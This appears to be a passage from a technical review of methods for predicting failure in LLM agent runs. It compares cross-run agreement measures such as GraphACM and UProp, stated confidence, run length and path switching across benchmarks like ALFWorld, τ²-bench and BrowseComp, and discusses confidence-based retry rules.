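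Suppose ten runs take three actions each. At the first state, five runs choose one action and five choose another. The two groups then reach different states, and the runs within each group agree on the second action. All ten runs then reach the same state and agree on the third action. The score is (10 × 0.44 + 5 + 5 + 10)/30, or 0.81. The early split lowers the score only at the first step, because the method doesn't compare the two groups while they are in different states.

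Ma and colleagues tested this on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, 200 from WebShop and 168 from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They used GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B at temperature 1.0. The rank correlation between the score and the share of runs that succeeded was 0.80 to 0.83 on ALFWorld, 0.57 to 0.74 on AppWorld and 0.25 to 0.40 on WebShop. They also labelled a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. GraphACM predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.729 for the best rival measure of agreement and 0.769 for the models' stated confidence.

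### Predicting a run outside the sample

Ma and colleagues compute both their score and their label from the same ten runs. If two runs happen to diverge from the others and fail, they lower the agreement and the success rate together, which strengthens the apparent link. The label also makes prediction easier, because the majority outcome of ten runs is less random than the outcome of one. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 20% of the time on the other half, and a score identifies the two halves perfectly. The AUROC would be 0.98 for predicting whether at least half of ten runs succeed, but only 0.80 for predicting whether one new run succeeds. Ma and colleagues' label may suit someone who wants to know which tasks an agent can do reliably, but someone about to act on one particular run needs a prediction for that run, which is harder.

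In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) used agreement between runs to predict whether one particular run had succeeded. For each task, they recorded that run at temperature zero, sampled three more at 0.7, and measured how much the first agreed with the other three. They tested five models on 200 tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telecom company.

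One of their simplest measures ignores the order of actions and divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either.

| Tasks | AUROC of shared action types, five models |
|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.68–0.77 |
| Retail | 0.64–0.74 |
| Telecom | 0.38–0.85 |
| Airline | 0.22–0.82 |

The ranges are wide partly because the samples are small. There are only 50 airline tasks, and for four of the five models the less common outcome occurred at most 13 times. The averages are still well below Ma and colleagues'. Even when Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best of four action-based measures for each combination of model and domain, the average AUROC was only 0.705.

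An AUROC below 0.5 means that successful runs agreed with the other runs less than failed ones did. This can happen when success is rare. Bouchard and Chauhan had another language model judge whether two runs led to the same outcome. Across τ²-bench, it said yes for 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 40% of pairs in which both failed and 22% of mixed pairs. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, the expected agreement with another run is therefore

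- 0.95*p* + 0.22(1 − *p*) for a successful run
- 0.22*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) for a failed run

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.20. Below that, a successful run looks like an outlier, because most of the runs it is compared with failed. GPT-4o mini completed 11% of the telecom tasks, and this measure had an AUROC of 0.34 there. The calculation applies averages over many tasks to a single one, so the 20% is only a rough guide. It is still a reason to check that an agent usually succeeds before using agreement to decide which of its runs to trust.

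The simulated customer also varied between runs. Bouchard and Chauhan set its temperature to zero, but it responded to whatever the agent said, so differences between whole runs reflect the variability of the conversation as well as the agent. To isolate the agent, they used the recorded airline runs of GPT-4o mini and sampled five alternatives for each of its 647 actions without executing them. This step-level agreement predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the best whole-run measure on the same tasks. With only 12 successes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

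### Run length as a rival explanation

As on WebArena, failed runs are often longer, and a long run has more chances to diverge from others. In Mehta's data, the number of steps and the number of distinct sequences had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.74, depending on the model. Agreement could therefore predict success partly because it reflects run length, which can be measured from a single run.

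Ma and colleagues did not include run length among their baselines, although it may explain much of their result on ALFWorld. Failed runs there averaged 46 to 48 steps and successful ones 15 to 23, with a limit of 50 steps. Most failed runs must have come close to the limit, so average run length alone would probably identify the failed tasks very well.

Their formula also lowers the score of long runs directly. A run adds to *n*(*v*) only once, however often it returns to a state, but every one of its actions counts in the denominator. For example, if ten runs all walk back and forth between the same two cupboards for 50 steps without touching anything, they act from only three states, including the initial one. Although the runs agree completely at each state, their score is only 30/500, or 0.06, because of the repetition.

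That penalty may be useful, since it lets GraphACM flag loops that an ordinary measure of agreement would miss. But it also means the score doesn't measure agreement alone. When Ma and colleagues removed the division by total length, failed tasks on ALFWorld tended to score higher than successful ones. They take this as a reason to keep the division, but it also leaves open how well agreement alone would predict success. Dividing by Σ *n*(*v*) instead would give the average agreement per visited state, without the penalty for repetition.

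About three quarters of GraphACM's average advantage over the best rival comes from ALFWorld, where it leads by 0.19. It leads by 0.03 on AppWorld and 0.04 on WebShop.

Bouchard and Chauhan did test whether length predicts success. On τ²-bench, the number of turns in the first run predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.83, and the number of tool calls did so with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.77. On the airline tasks, the number of tool calls was a better predictor than all six of their agreement measures for three of the five models, and it required no additional runs. Length was a much weaker predictor on the retail tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the AUROC was 0.59 for turns and 0.56 for tool calls, compared with 0.68 for shared action types. So agreement can't be just a stand-in for length on every task. They did not combine length and agreement in one model, which would show how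 much agreement adds to a prediction based on length.

The length of a run may be mainly a sign of task difficulty. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) cites work on coding agents by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that the link between long runs and failure largely reversed once they controlled for difficulty.

### Which measure works in which environment

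Ma and colleagues compared several earlier measures on the same runs. The table gives the range of AUROC across their three models.

| What the measure compares | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct action sequences | 0.66–0.87 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Order of action names | 0.52–0.78 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Arguments at the same step | 0.73–0.78 | 0.70–0.89 | 0.61–0.68 |
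| Set of action types | 0.51–0.90 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.50 |
| Frequency of action types | 0.44–0.68 | 0.69–0.84 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Actions at matched states (GraphACM) | 0.91–0.96 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.64–0.72 |

Several of the weak results occur because the measure is too fine for runs to match or too coarse to register differences between them. On AppWorld, the agents used between 173 and 227 different functions, so ten runs of a task almost always produce ten distinct sequences, and counting them doesn't help predict success. On WebShop, nearly every run searches, clicks and buys, so the set of action types is the same for every task and its AUROC is exactly 0.50.

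The importance of arguments also depends on the environment. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact and sending an email, with simulated tools. One measure compared the order of tool names. It counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1. The other measure compared the arguments at each step. Where the tool order was most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% where it was least consistent. Consistency of arguments had almost no correlation with correctness (0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

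That conclusion is too general. Yagubyan's scoring required each run to use certain tools, so a run that skipped one both failed and lowered the agreement in tool order, which created part of the link between agreement and success. Runs on these tasks can also succeed with different arguments, since an agent can word a search or an email in many ways. On ALFWorld, by contrast, "go to" makes up 41 to 60% of all actions, and only its argument shows where the agent went. When Ma and colleagues ignored arguments, GraphACM's AUROC with GPT-5.4 mini fell from 0.91 to 0.81 on ALFWorld but barely changed on AppWorld, where the function names describe most of the decision.

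Comparing final answers makes sense when the task is to answer a question, as on HotpotQA, but less so when the task is to change something. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, agreement between the agents' closing messages, which only report what the agents did, was the weakest whole-run signal on average, with an AUROC of 0.60. A model's judgment of whether two runs led to the same outcome averaged 0.69 and was the best measure in several airline and retail cases.

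None of these studies used WebArena. The most similar benchmark they used is WebShop, where agreement was least informative. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because WebShop runs are short and follow a fixed pattern, so failed runs can look just like successful ones. WebArena tasks are more varied, which might make agreement more informative, but its agents also use only a handful of action types, so comparing those types would probably reveal little. Matching states would be harder too, because two runs can reach the same page after making different changes elsewhere on the site.

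## How early in a long task does uncertainty predict failure?

Comparing whole runs can warn of failure only after the agent has attempted the task several times. A warning partway through a single run would be more useful because someone could stop the run before it wasted more computation or placed a wrong order. In the largest test on research tasks, a model's uncertainty did little to help predict the outcome until the run was almost over. On command-line tasks, it helped much earlier. Neither test measured agreement among actions resampled during the run, so it is still unclear how early that agreement can predict failure.

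### Uncertainty at each point in a run

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on questions that require long searches. It used 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from the Chinese version of BrowseComp, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems. The agent could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. Each model attempted every question eight times. Runs averaged 31.6 steps on BrowseComp, 20.7 on the Chinese version and 13.5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

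At every step, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. They cut each run of at least 11 steps at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its final length, and checked how well the signals up to that point predicted the outcome.

Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At 90% of the run, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC for stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at completion. Using the lowest confidence stated so far, instead of the latest, raised its halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

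This test lines runs up by percentage complete, which someone watching a live run can't know until it ends. At step 20, a run is 80% complete if it will stop at step 25, but only 25% complete if it will stop at step 80. Lining runs up this way also removes the information in the step number, which can be considerable if failed runs last longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested four models over up to 50 steps and found that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

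The second is that no prompt asked the models whether they would complete the task. The main prompt asked how likely the next action was to retrieve relevant information. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts with one model, and both asked for the probability that continuing on the *current path* would lead to the right answer. The early signal was weak with all three prompts. But an agent could reasonably give its current path a 30% chance and the whole task an 80% chance, because it can try something else. A prompt about the whole task might predict failure better early on.

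### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one search direction for another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify a person who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
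| 2 | Search for the same thing in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to searching for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to combining the Nobel laureate, the headmaster and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates among his school's former pupils | 90% |
| 7 | Open a page to confirm the answer | 95% |

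The answer, Bartels, was correct. The agent's confidence was lowest at the midpoint, so a rule that stopped low-confidence runs would have ended this one just before it found the right person. The first two ratings were for searches that the agent soon dropped.

Li and colleagues counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". Human annotations of 200 runs showed that this method was almost never wrong when it found a switch, but that it missed about a quarter of the switches.

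| Benchmark | Runs with a detected switch | Average switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 86.8% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | 69.7% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 1.3 |

They then lined the runs up by their last switch. In the five steps before it, the rank correlation between stated confidence and correctness stayed between -0.15 and 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had reached 0.3 to 0.5. With GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, stated confidence became more predictive at every difficulty level, so hard questions causing more switches don't fully explain the pattern. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

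This shows that confidence becomes informative after the last switch, but not that the end of switching is the cause. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. In the Bartels run, confidence jumped when a search found a good candidate, and the agent stopped switching for the same reason. If confidence also stays uninformative until near the end in runs that never switch, switching can't be the main explanation. In any case, someone watching a run can't tell whether its latest switch will be its last.

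Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They expected earlier signals of failure there because commands change files and settings, which makes it harder to abandon an approach. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence.

| Tasks | Model | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
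| Research | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| Research | GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| TerminalBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| TerminalBench | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| TerminalBench | GLM-4.7 | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

So early prediction is possible on some tasks. Li and colleagues note that agents switched less on TerminalBench than on BrowseComp, which fits their explanation. But agents switched more on TerminalBench (in 50.0% of runs, 2.1 times on average) than on Humanity's Last Exam, a research benchmark with weak early signals, so the number of switches can't explain the whole difference. A model may also be able to tell from the start which command-line tasks are hard. That would fit the figures for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which barely change between 20% and 70% of the run.

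WebArena has both read-only tasks and tasks that change the site, so uncertainty may become informative at different times within the same benchmark.

### Intervening during a run or retrying after it

Li and colleagues also worked out what would happen if someone treated every run below a confidence threshold as a failure. On average, 62% of runs failed. In 1,000 such runs, their figures imply roughly the following:

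| When the threshold applies | Threshold | Failures flagged, of 620 | Successes flagged, of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 384 | 181 |
| Halfway | 90% | 595 | 335 |
| At completion | 80% | 285 | 15 |
| At completion | 90% | 471 | 64 |

The lower threshold would interrupt nearly half of the runs that were going to succeed, and the higher one would interrupt almost all of them. The same thresholds produce far fewer false alarms at completion.

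They then compared two existing methods that act on stated confidence. AUQ pauses the agent when its confidence drops below 80% and has it reflect and plan again within the same run. BrowseConf-Neg waits for the run to finish. If the final confidence is below 90%, it restarts the task, for up to ten runs, and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on all three benchmarks, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate than AUQ for a similar number of steps, and its accuracy rose with each retry.

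This is good evidence for retrying on research questions, but weaker evidence about when to check the signal, because the two methods also respond to it differently. One asks the agent to reconsider, and the other restarts it with a hint. Restarting runs at the midpoint would test timing more fairly, and restarting finished runs at random would show how much the confidence score contributes.

Retrying also requires a task that can safely be repeated. If an action can't be undone, checking just before it could be worthwhile even if the check raises many false alarms.

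### What is known about early agreement

The title of *Last Step Matters* refers to "early uncertainty" in general, but its early tests covered only stated confidence and token probabilities. Li and colleagues also computed ten measures of agreement, all across finished runs. They explain that such measures need completed answers or trajectories. Run-level agreement does need them, but step-level agreement can be measured by resampling actions at intermediate steps, which they did not do.

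Token probabilities are an imperfect substitute for resampling. A model usually reasons before it acts, and once its reasoning has settled on a search query, the tokens of that query are almost certain. Resampling the whole step regenerates the reasoning and may produce a different query. It could therefore detect uncertainty that the token probabilities of a single output miss.

Path switching is some reason to expect agreement to be a weak early signal too. Ten samples at the start of the Bartels run might all have agreed on searching for a headmaster who became an ambassador, but the agent abandoned that search two steps later. On WebArena-Lite, the gap in vote entropy between failed and successful runs did widen at later steps.

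Mehta came closest to an early test of agreement by comparing the actions of ten separate runs step by step on 100 HotpotQA questions. Agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B. With 100 questions, of which about a fifth to a quarter have wrong answers, the standard error is around 0.07, so none of these results is clearly better than guessing.

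But this does not test step-level agreement, because runs that took different first actions may be in different states by the second step. For Llama, only 38% of pairs of runs agreed at the first step. A better test would compare only runs that took the same first action, or resample the second action within one run.

However, another result in Mehta suggests that early divergence may predict failure, though only weakly. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs diverged by the second step, and 85.8% where they diverged later. Taken alone, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.6. This result is based on all 200 questions and on the point of first divergence instead of the rate of agreement, which may be why it differs from the other result.

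### Combining the steps into one score

Any early warning based on several steps needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change which run looks more doubtful. Suppose run A has ten steps, with a top vote share of 0.5 at one early step and 1.0 at the other nine, while run B has a top vote share of 0.9 at every step. Run B looks more doubtful if the rule averages the steps, because its mean is 0.9 and run A's is 0.95, but run A looks more doubtful if the rule takes the lowest share.

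| Rule | Run A | Run B | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.90 | B |
| Lowest share (maximum uncertainty) | 0.50 | 0.90 | A |
| Last step | 1.00 | 0.90 | B |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.35 | B |

Taking the mean gives every step equal weight. Taking the lowest share assumes the run is only as reliable as its most doubtful step, and it penalizes long runs because they have more steps at which agreement could be low. Using the last step assumes the agent's latest judgment reflects everything that came before.

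The product makes the strongest assumptions. It treats each share as the probability that the step is right, and assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that no error can be repaired. The example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* has two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 0.25. If both depend on the same coin toss, the run succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ,

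P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

In that survey's own experiments on ALFWorld, steps tended to succeed together for both models tested, so the product of average success rates underestimated the chance of completing a sequence of steps without an error. Multiplying the probability that each step succeeds *given that all earlier ones did* corrects for this. The corrected product still assumes that errors are permanent, although agents that switch paths often recover.

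The best way to combine scores from a run's steps depends on the signal. For stated confidence in Li and colleagues' finished runs, the last step had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the mean and 0.69 for the lowest value. With DeepSeek-V3.2, average token entropy had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.38, meaning that runs with *less* average uncertainty failed more often. Oh and colleagues averaged three signals over customer-service runs from τ²-bench and got AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end in failed runs than in successful ones.

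Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, weighted the steps instead of treating them equally. Their score for a run of *N* steps is

*U*(run) = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*Wᵢ Uᵢ*)²],

where *Uᵢ* is a step's uncertainty, based on token probabilities, and *Wᵢ* is its weight. The weight is higher if the agent seems to have strayed from the question or if what it observed doesn't fit its action. Across nine combinations of model and question set, the AUROC averaged 0.63 for the final step alone, 0.65 for the mean over steps, 0.67 for the unweighted version of this formula, and 0.74 with weights learned from hand-labelled runs. The weights thus mattered much more than the type of average. Since they measure whether the agent is on track, they might predict failure fairly well even without the uncertainty scores.

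None of those scores used agreement. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, did sample repeatedly at each step. They collected ten runs per task and ten samples at every step of each run, and divided the uncertainty of an action *yₜ* into two parts:

*H*(*yₜ*) = *H*(*yₜ* | earlier actions) + *I*(*yₜ* ; earlier actions).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier actions are known, which resampling at that step measures. The second, called *mutual information*, is the uncertainty inherited from earlier choices. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two menus, and the menu determines its next click, which differs between the two. Within any one run, samples of that click all agree, so the first part is zero. The inherited part is ln 2, or 0.69.

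UProp adds both parts over all steps, which gives 0.69 for the first action and 0 + 0.69 for the second, or 1.39 in total. The run's entropy is only 0.69, because only one choice was uncertain, although Duan and colleagues present 1.39 as this entropy. The total is higher because UProp counts early uncertainty again at each later step, so the method is better understood as a rule that gives more weight to early disagreement. It estimates the inherited part from how closely the other samples at an earlier step match the action the agent took, so this part effectively measures step-level agreement.

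The table gives the average AUROC for five models, all now superseded, on Linux tasks from AgentBench and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. Every measure except UProp is a simple average over steps.

| Measure | Linux tasks | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording among samples | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of meaning among samples | 0.69 | 0.53 |
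| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Entropy from token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| UProp | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Simple agreement among the sampled texts was moderately informative on the Linux tasks and almost useless on StrategyQA. On the Linux tasks, the inherited part of UProp alone averaged 0.74, compared with 0.68 for similarity of wording. This suggests that disagreement early in a run may deserve more weight than a plain average gives it, although the two measures differ in other ways too. Duan and colleagues scored only complete runs, so these figures don't show how early in a run agreement begins to predict the outcome. Cutting each of their runs after a few steps and recomputing the agreement scores would be a good way to find out.

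### Repeated actions as an earlier warning

Other information in a partial run can predict failure better than the model's stated confidence does. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. GLM-5.1's risk score had an AUROC of 0.62 after 10% of the run and 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 at both points for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. The risk score remained the better predictor through 90% of the run, but at completion its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.93 for stated confidence.

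*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of information into a score called RUPA. The score treats a run as a graph and links each step to earlier ones that it follows, repeats, extends or responds to. Uncertainty spreads along these links, so a doubtful step still affects the score if later steps depend on it. Links between repeated actions have the highest preset strength.

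Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA. For complete runs, AUROC averaged 0.71 for RUPA, 0.67 for SAUP, 0.66 for UProp and 0.64 for token entropy. With gpt-oss-120b, the model in the main WebArena-Lite study, token entropy was no better than guessing (0.49) and RUPA reached only 0.58. They also cut one model's runs short on two of the benchmarks, and RUPA predicted failure better than the other methods at each cutoff. They did not test a vote-based measure, which would miss any repetition that all the samples agree on.

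## Is agreement a better warning than the model's own stated confidence?

Agreement among runs predicts success better than the model's stated confidence in some studies and worse in others. The results conflict mostly because stated confidence varies widely in how well it predicts success. Its AUROC in the table below ranges from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.92. Changing the task can change which signal predicts better, even with the same models and prompts, but the studies also differ in other ways whose effects can't be separated using the published data.

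The table gives AUROC for predicting success or failure. Ranges cover the models in a study.

| Study | Tasks | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | HotpotQA | 0.65–0.74 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Ma and colleagues (GraphACM) | ALFWorld, AppWorld and WebShop, average | 0.811 | 0.769 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Tool use and customer service, average | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| Li and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*) | BrowseComp | 0.84–0.86 | 0.90–0.92 |
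| Li and colleagues | BrowseComp, Chinese version | 0.84 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Li and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.78–0.82 | 0.74–0.76 |

The table favors agreement. For Li and colleagues, the agreement column shows the best of ten agreement measures for each model and benchmark. For Bouchard and Chauhan, it averages the best of four action-based measures in each case, while the self-assessment average uses the best of only two kinds of self-assessment.

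The result also depends on how one measures agreement. In the study by Ma and colleagues, all six simpler agreement measures had a lower average AUROC than stated confidence. Counting distinct action sequences, one of Mehta's measures, averaged 0.632 and did worse than stated confidence in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Only GraphACM, which compares actions at matched states, had a higher average than stated confidence. More than half of its lead comes from ALFWorld, where its penalty for long runs probably helped. The 95% confidence intervals of the two averages also overlap (0.79 to 0.84 for GraphACM and 0.74 to 0.80 for stated confidence).

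On Humanity's Last Exam, the best agreement measure was discrete semantic entropy, the vote entropy after grouping equivalent answers. Its AUROC beat that of stated confidence by 0.08 with GLM-4.7 but by only 0.02 with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. With 157 questions, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the smaller gap could easily be chance. Mehta's gaps are larger, at 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.19 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Llama 3.1 70B. With 100 questions, the gap for Claude could still be chance, but the gap for Llama probably isn't.

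### How the models stated their confidence

After each run, Mehta asked the model in a separate call to rate itself from 0 to 100. Ma and colleagues had the agent say whether each of its ten runs had succeeded, yes or no, and give a probability.

Bouchard and Chauhan had the model judge only one run per task. They gave it the transcript up to the agent's last action and told it to count partial completion, wrong arguments and skipped confirmations as failure. The model answered yes or no and stated the probability that its answer was right, so a "no" with a probability of 0.8 became a confidence of 0.2. They also tried *P(True)*, in which the model replies with only TRUE or FALSE and the score is the probability it assigns to TRUE.

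Li and colleagues had the model rate its confidence in the last field of each tool call, after its reasoning and the other arguments. They used the final rating from the run.

Using a separate call to ask for confidence doesn't make stated confidence useless in general, so it may not explain why stated confidence was so weak in Mehta's results. Bouchard and Chauhan also used a separate call, and P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the BFCL tool-use tasks. Li and colleagues tried a separate call after every step with one model on both BrowseComp sets, and confidence still became much more predictive near the end.

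The wording or the scale could still matter. If a model rates nearly every run at 95, most pairs of runs are tied and the AUROC is close to 0.5. Mehta doesn't report how the ratings were distributed. Asking the same models about the same runs with Bouchard and Chauhan's prompt would show how much the wording contributed.

### Predicting one run or the whole task

Stated confidence describes one run and run-level agreement describes a set of runs, so a comparison can favour either signal depending on which outcome they are used to predict.

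Mehta predicted whether the majority answer of several runs was wrong. Averaging the runs' stated confidence can fail at this even when stated confidence perfectly separates correct runs from incorrect ones. Suppose that on one question, three of five runs give the right answer with a confidence of 90, and the other two give a wrong answer with a confidence of 50. On another question, all five runs give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 80. Every correct run has a higher rating than every incorrect one, but the average rating is 74 for the question with the right majority answer and 80 for the other. Mehta doesn't say how the study combined the ratings from the five runs, but any plain average has this problem.

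Ma and colleagues also predicted whether at least half of a task's ten runs succeeded, whereas Li and colleagues tested stated confidence on single runs. If Li and colleagues tested agreement on single runs too, agreement was at a disadvantage, because all eight runs of a question share one agreement score, which can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

The results across studies fit this explanation. Agreement is the better predictor in both studies of whole-task outcomes, while stated confidence is better on BrowseComp. But the choice of outcome can't explain why Mehta's ratings were so close to guessing, because Ma and colleagues' ratings had an average AUROC of 0.769 for a similar outcome. Li and colleagues have eight runs of every question, so they could measure the effect directly by scoring both signals against single runs and then against majority answers.

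### Tasks and models

Two studies that used the same models and prompts on different tasks show that the task affects whether agreement is a better warning than stated confidence. In Li and colleagues' study, stated confidence was better on both BrowseComp sets, but agreement was better on Humanity's Last Exam.

The reversal is sharper in Bouchard and Chauhan's study. For all five models, P(True) predicted success better than overlap in action types on BFCL, but the best agreement measure beat the best self-assessment on the airline tasks. The airline gap was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, with an AUROC of 0.87 for agreement and 0.43 for self-assessment. It was also the only one of the five airline gaps clearly larger than chance would produce.

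The results on BrowseComp are probably strong because a search agent can often tell that it has failed. If it has read thirty pages without finding a person who fits the description, its answer is a guess, and this is clear from the record of the search. In HotpotQA, the agent has ten paragraphs that usually contain something plausible, so a wrong answer may look as well supported as a right one. An airline agent that misapplies a refund rule may likewise see no sign of the mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test could use only the BrowseComp runs that ended with a page supporting the answer, and check whether stated confidence still predicts which are correct.

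Newer models might also be better at judging their own work, since Li and colleagues' models are mostly more recent than Mehta's. But age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini is older than all three models in Mehta's comparison, and its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.85 on telecom tasks and 0.40 on airline tasks. No study ran Mehta's models on BrowseComp or Li and colleagues' models on HotpotQA, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. None of the studies in the table used WebArena.

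### Retrying when confidence is low

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used stated confidence to decide when a search agent should try again. It tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. The agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with its final answer. The prompt didn't allow it to reply that it couldn't find an answer, so an agent that had found nothing had to guess.

On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b had close to zero accuracy when their stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice their overall average when it was above 95%. Both were still overconfident. When confidence was between 90% and 94%, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 53% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b did no better. Coding agents are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 overestimated their chances of success, both before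 starting and after finishing. Their true success rates were 22% to 35%.

Overconfidence doesn't prevent a retry rule from working, because the rule only needs a suitable threshold. Ou and colleagues chose theirs on a separate set of questions. They took the lowest threshold at which the answers above it were at least *k*% more accurate, in relative terms, than all answers together. With *k* = 20 and an overall accuracy of 30%, for example, the answers above the threshold must be right at least 36% of the time. The agent then works as follows:

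1. It attempts the question and states its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches the threshold, it returns the answer.
3. If not, it tries again, up to ten attempts in all.
4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the answer with the highest confidence.

In one version, each attempt starts from scratch. In another, BrowseConf-Neg, the agent sees its earlier low-confidence answers and has to give a different one. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

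| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese version | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 38.0% (1) | 29.5% (1) | 51.1% (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5% (10) | 50.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 53.3% (10) | 38.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
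| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Retrying from scratch took far fewer attempts than a majority vote, and it beat the vote in three of the four cases and came within a point of it in the fourth. BrowseConf-Neg did better still in three cases, but lost five points with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions. That model answered half of those questions correctly on its first attempt, so more of its low-confidence answers may have been correct, and the instruction to give a different answer would have made it discard them.

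Ou and colleagues' method uses fewer attempts partly because it stops early, which a vote could also do, for example by stopping as soon as three answers agree. They compared their method only with votes that always used ten attempts, so their results don't show how much of the reduction requires stated confidence.

Selecting answers by either signal also missed many correct ones. With gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, at least one of ten attempts was correct on 70.3% of questions, well above the accuracy of any method in the table.

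### What each signal costs

Stated confidence takes much less compute than measuring agreement. It adds a few tokens if the agent includes it in its final answer. A separate call takes more compute because the model has to read the transcript again, but usually still much less than another run, in which the agent processes its growing history at every step.

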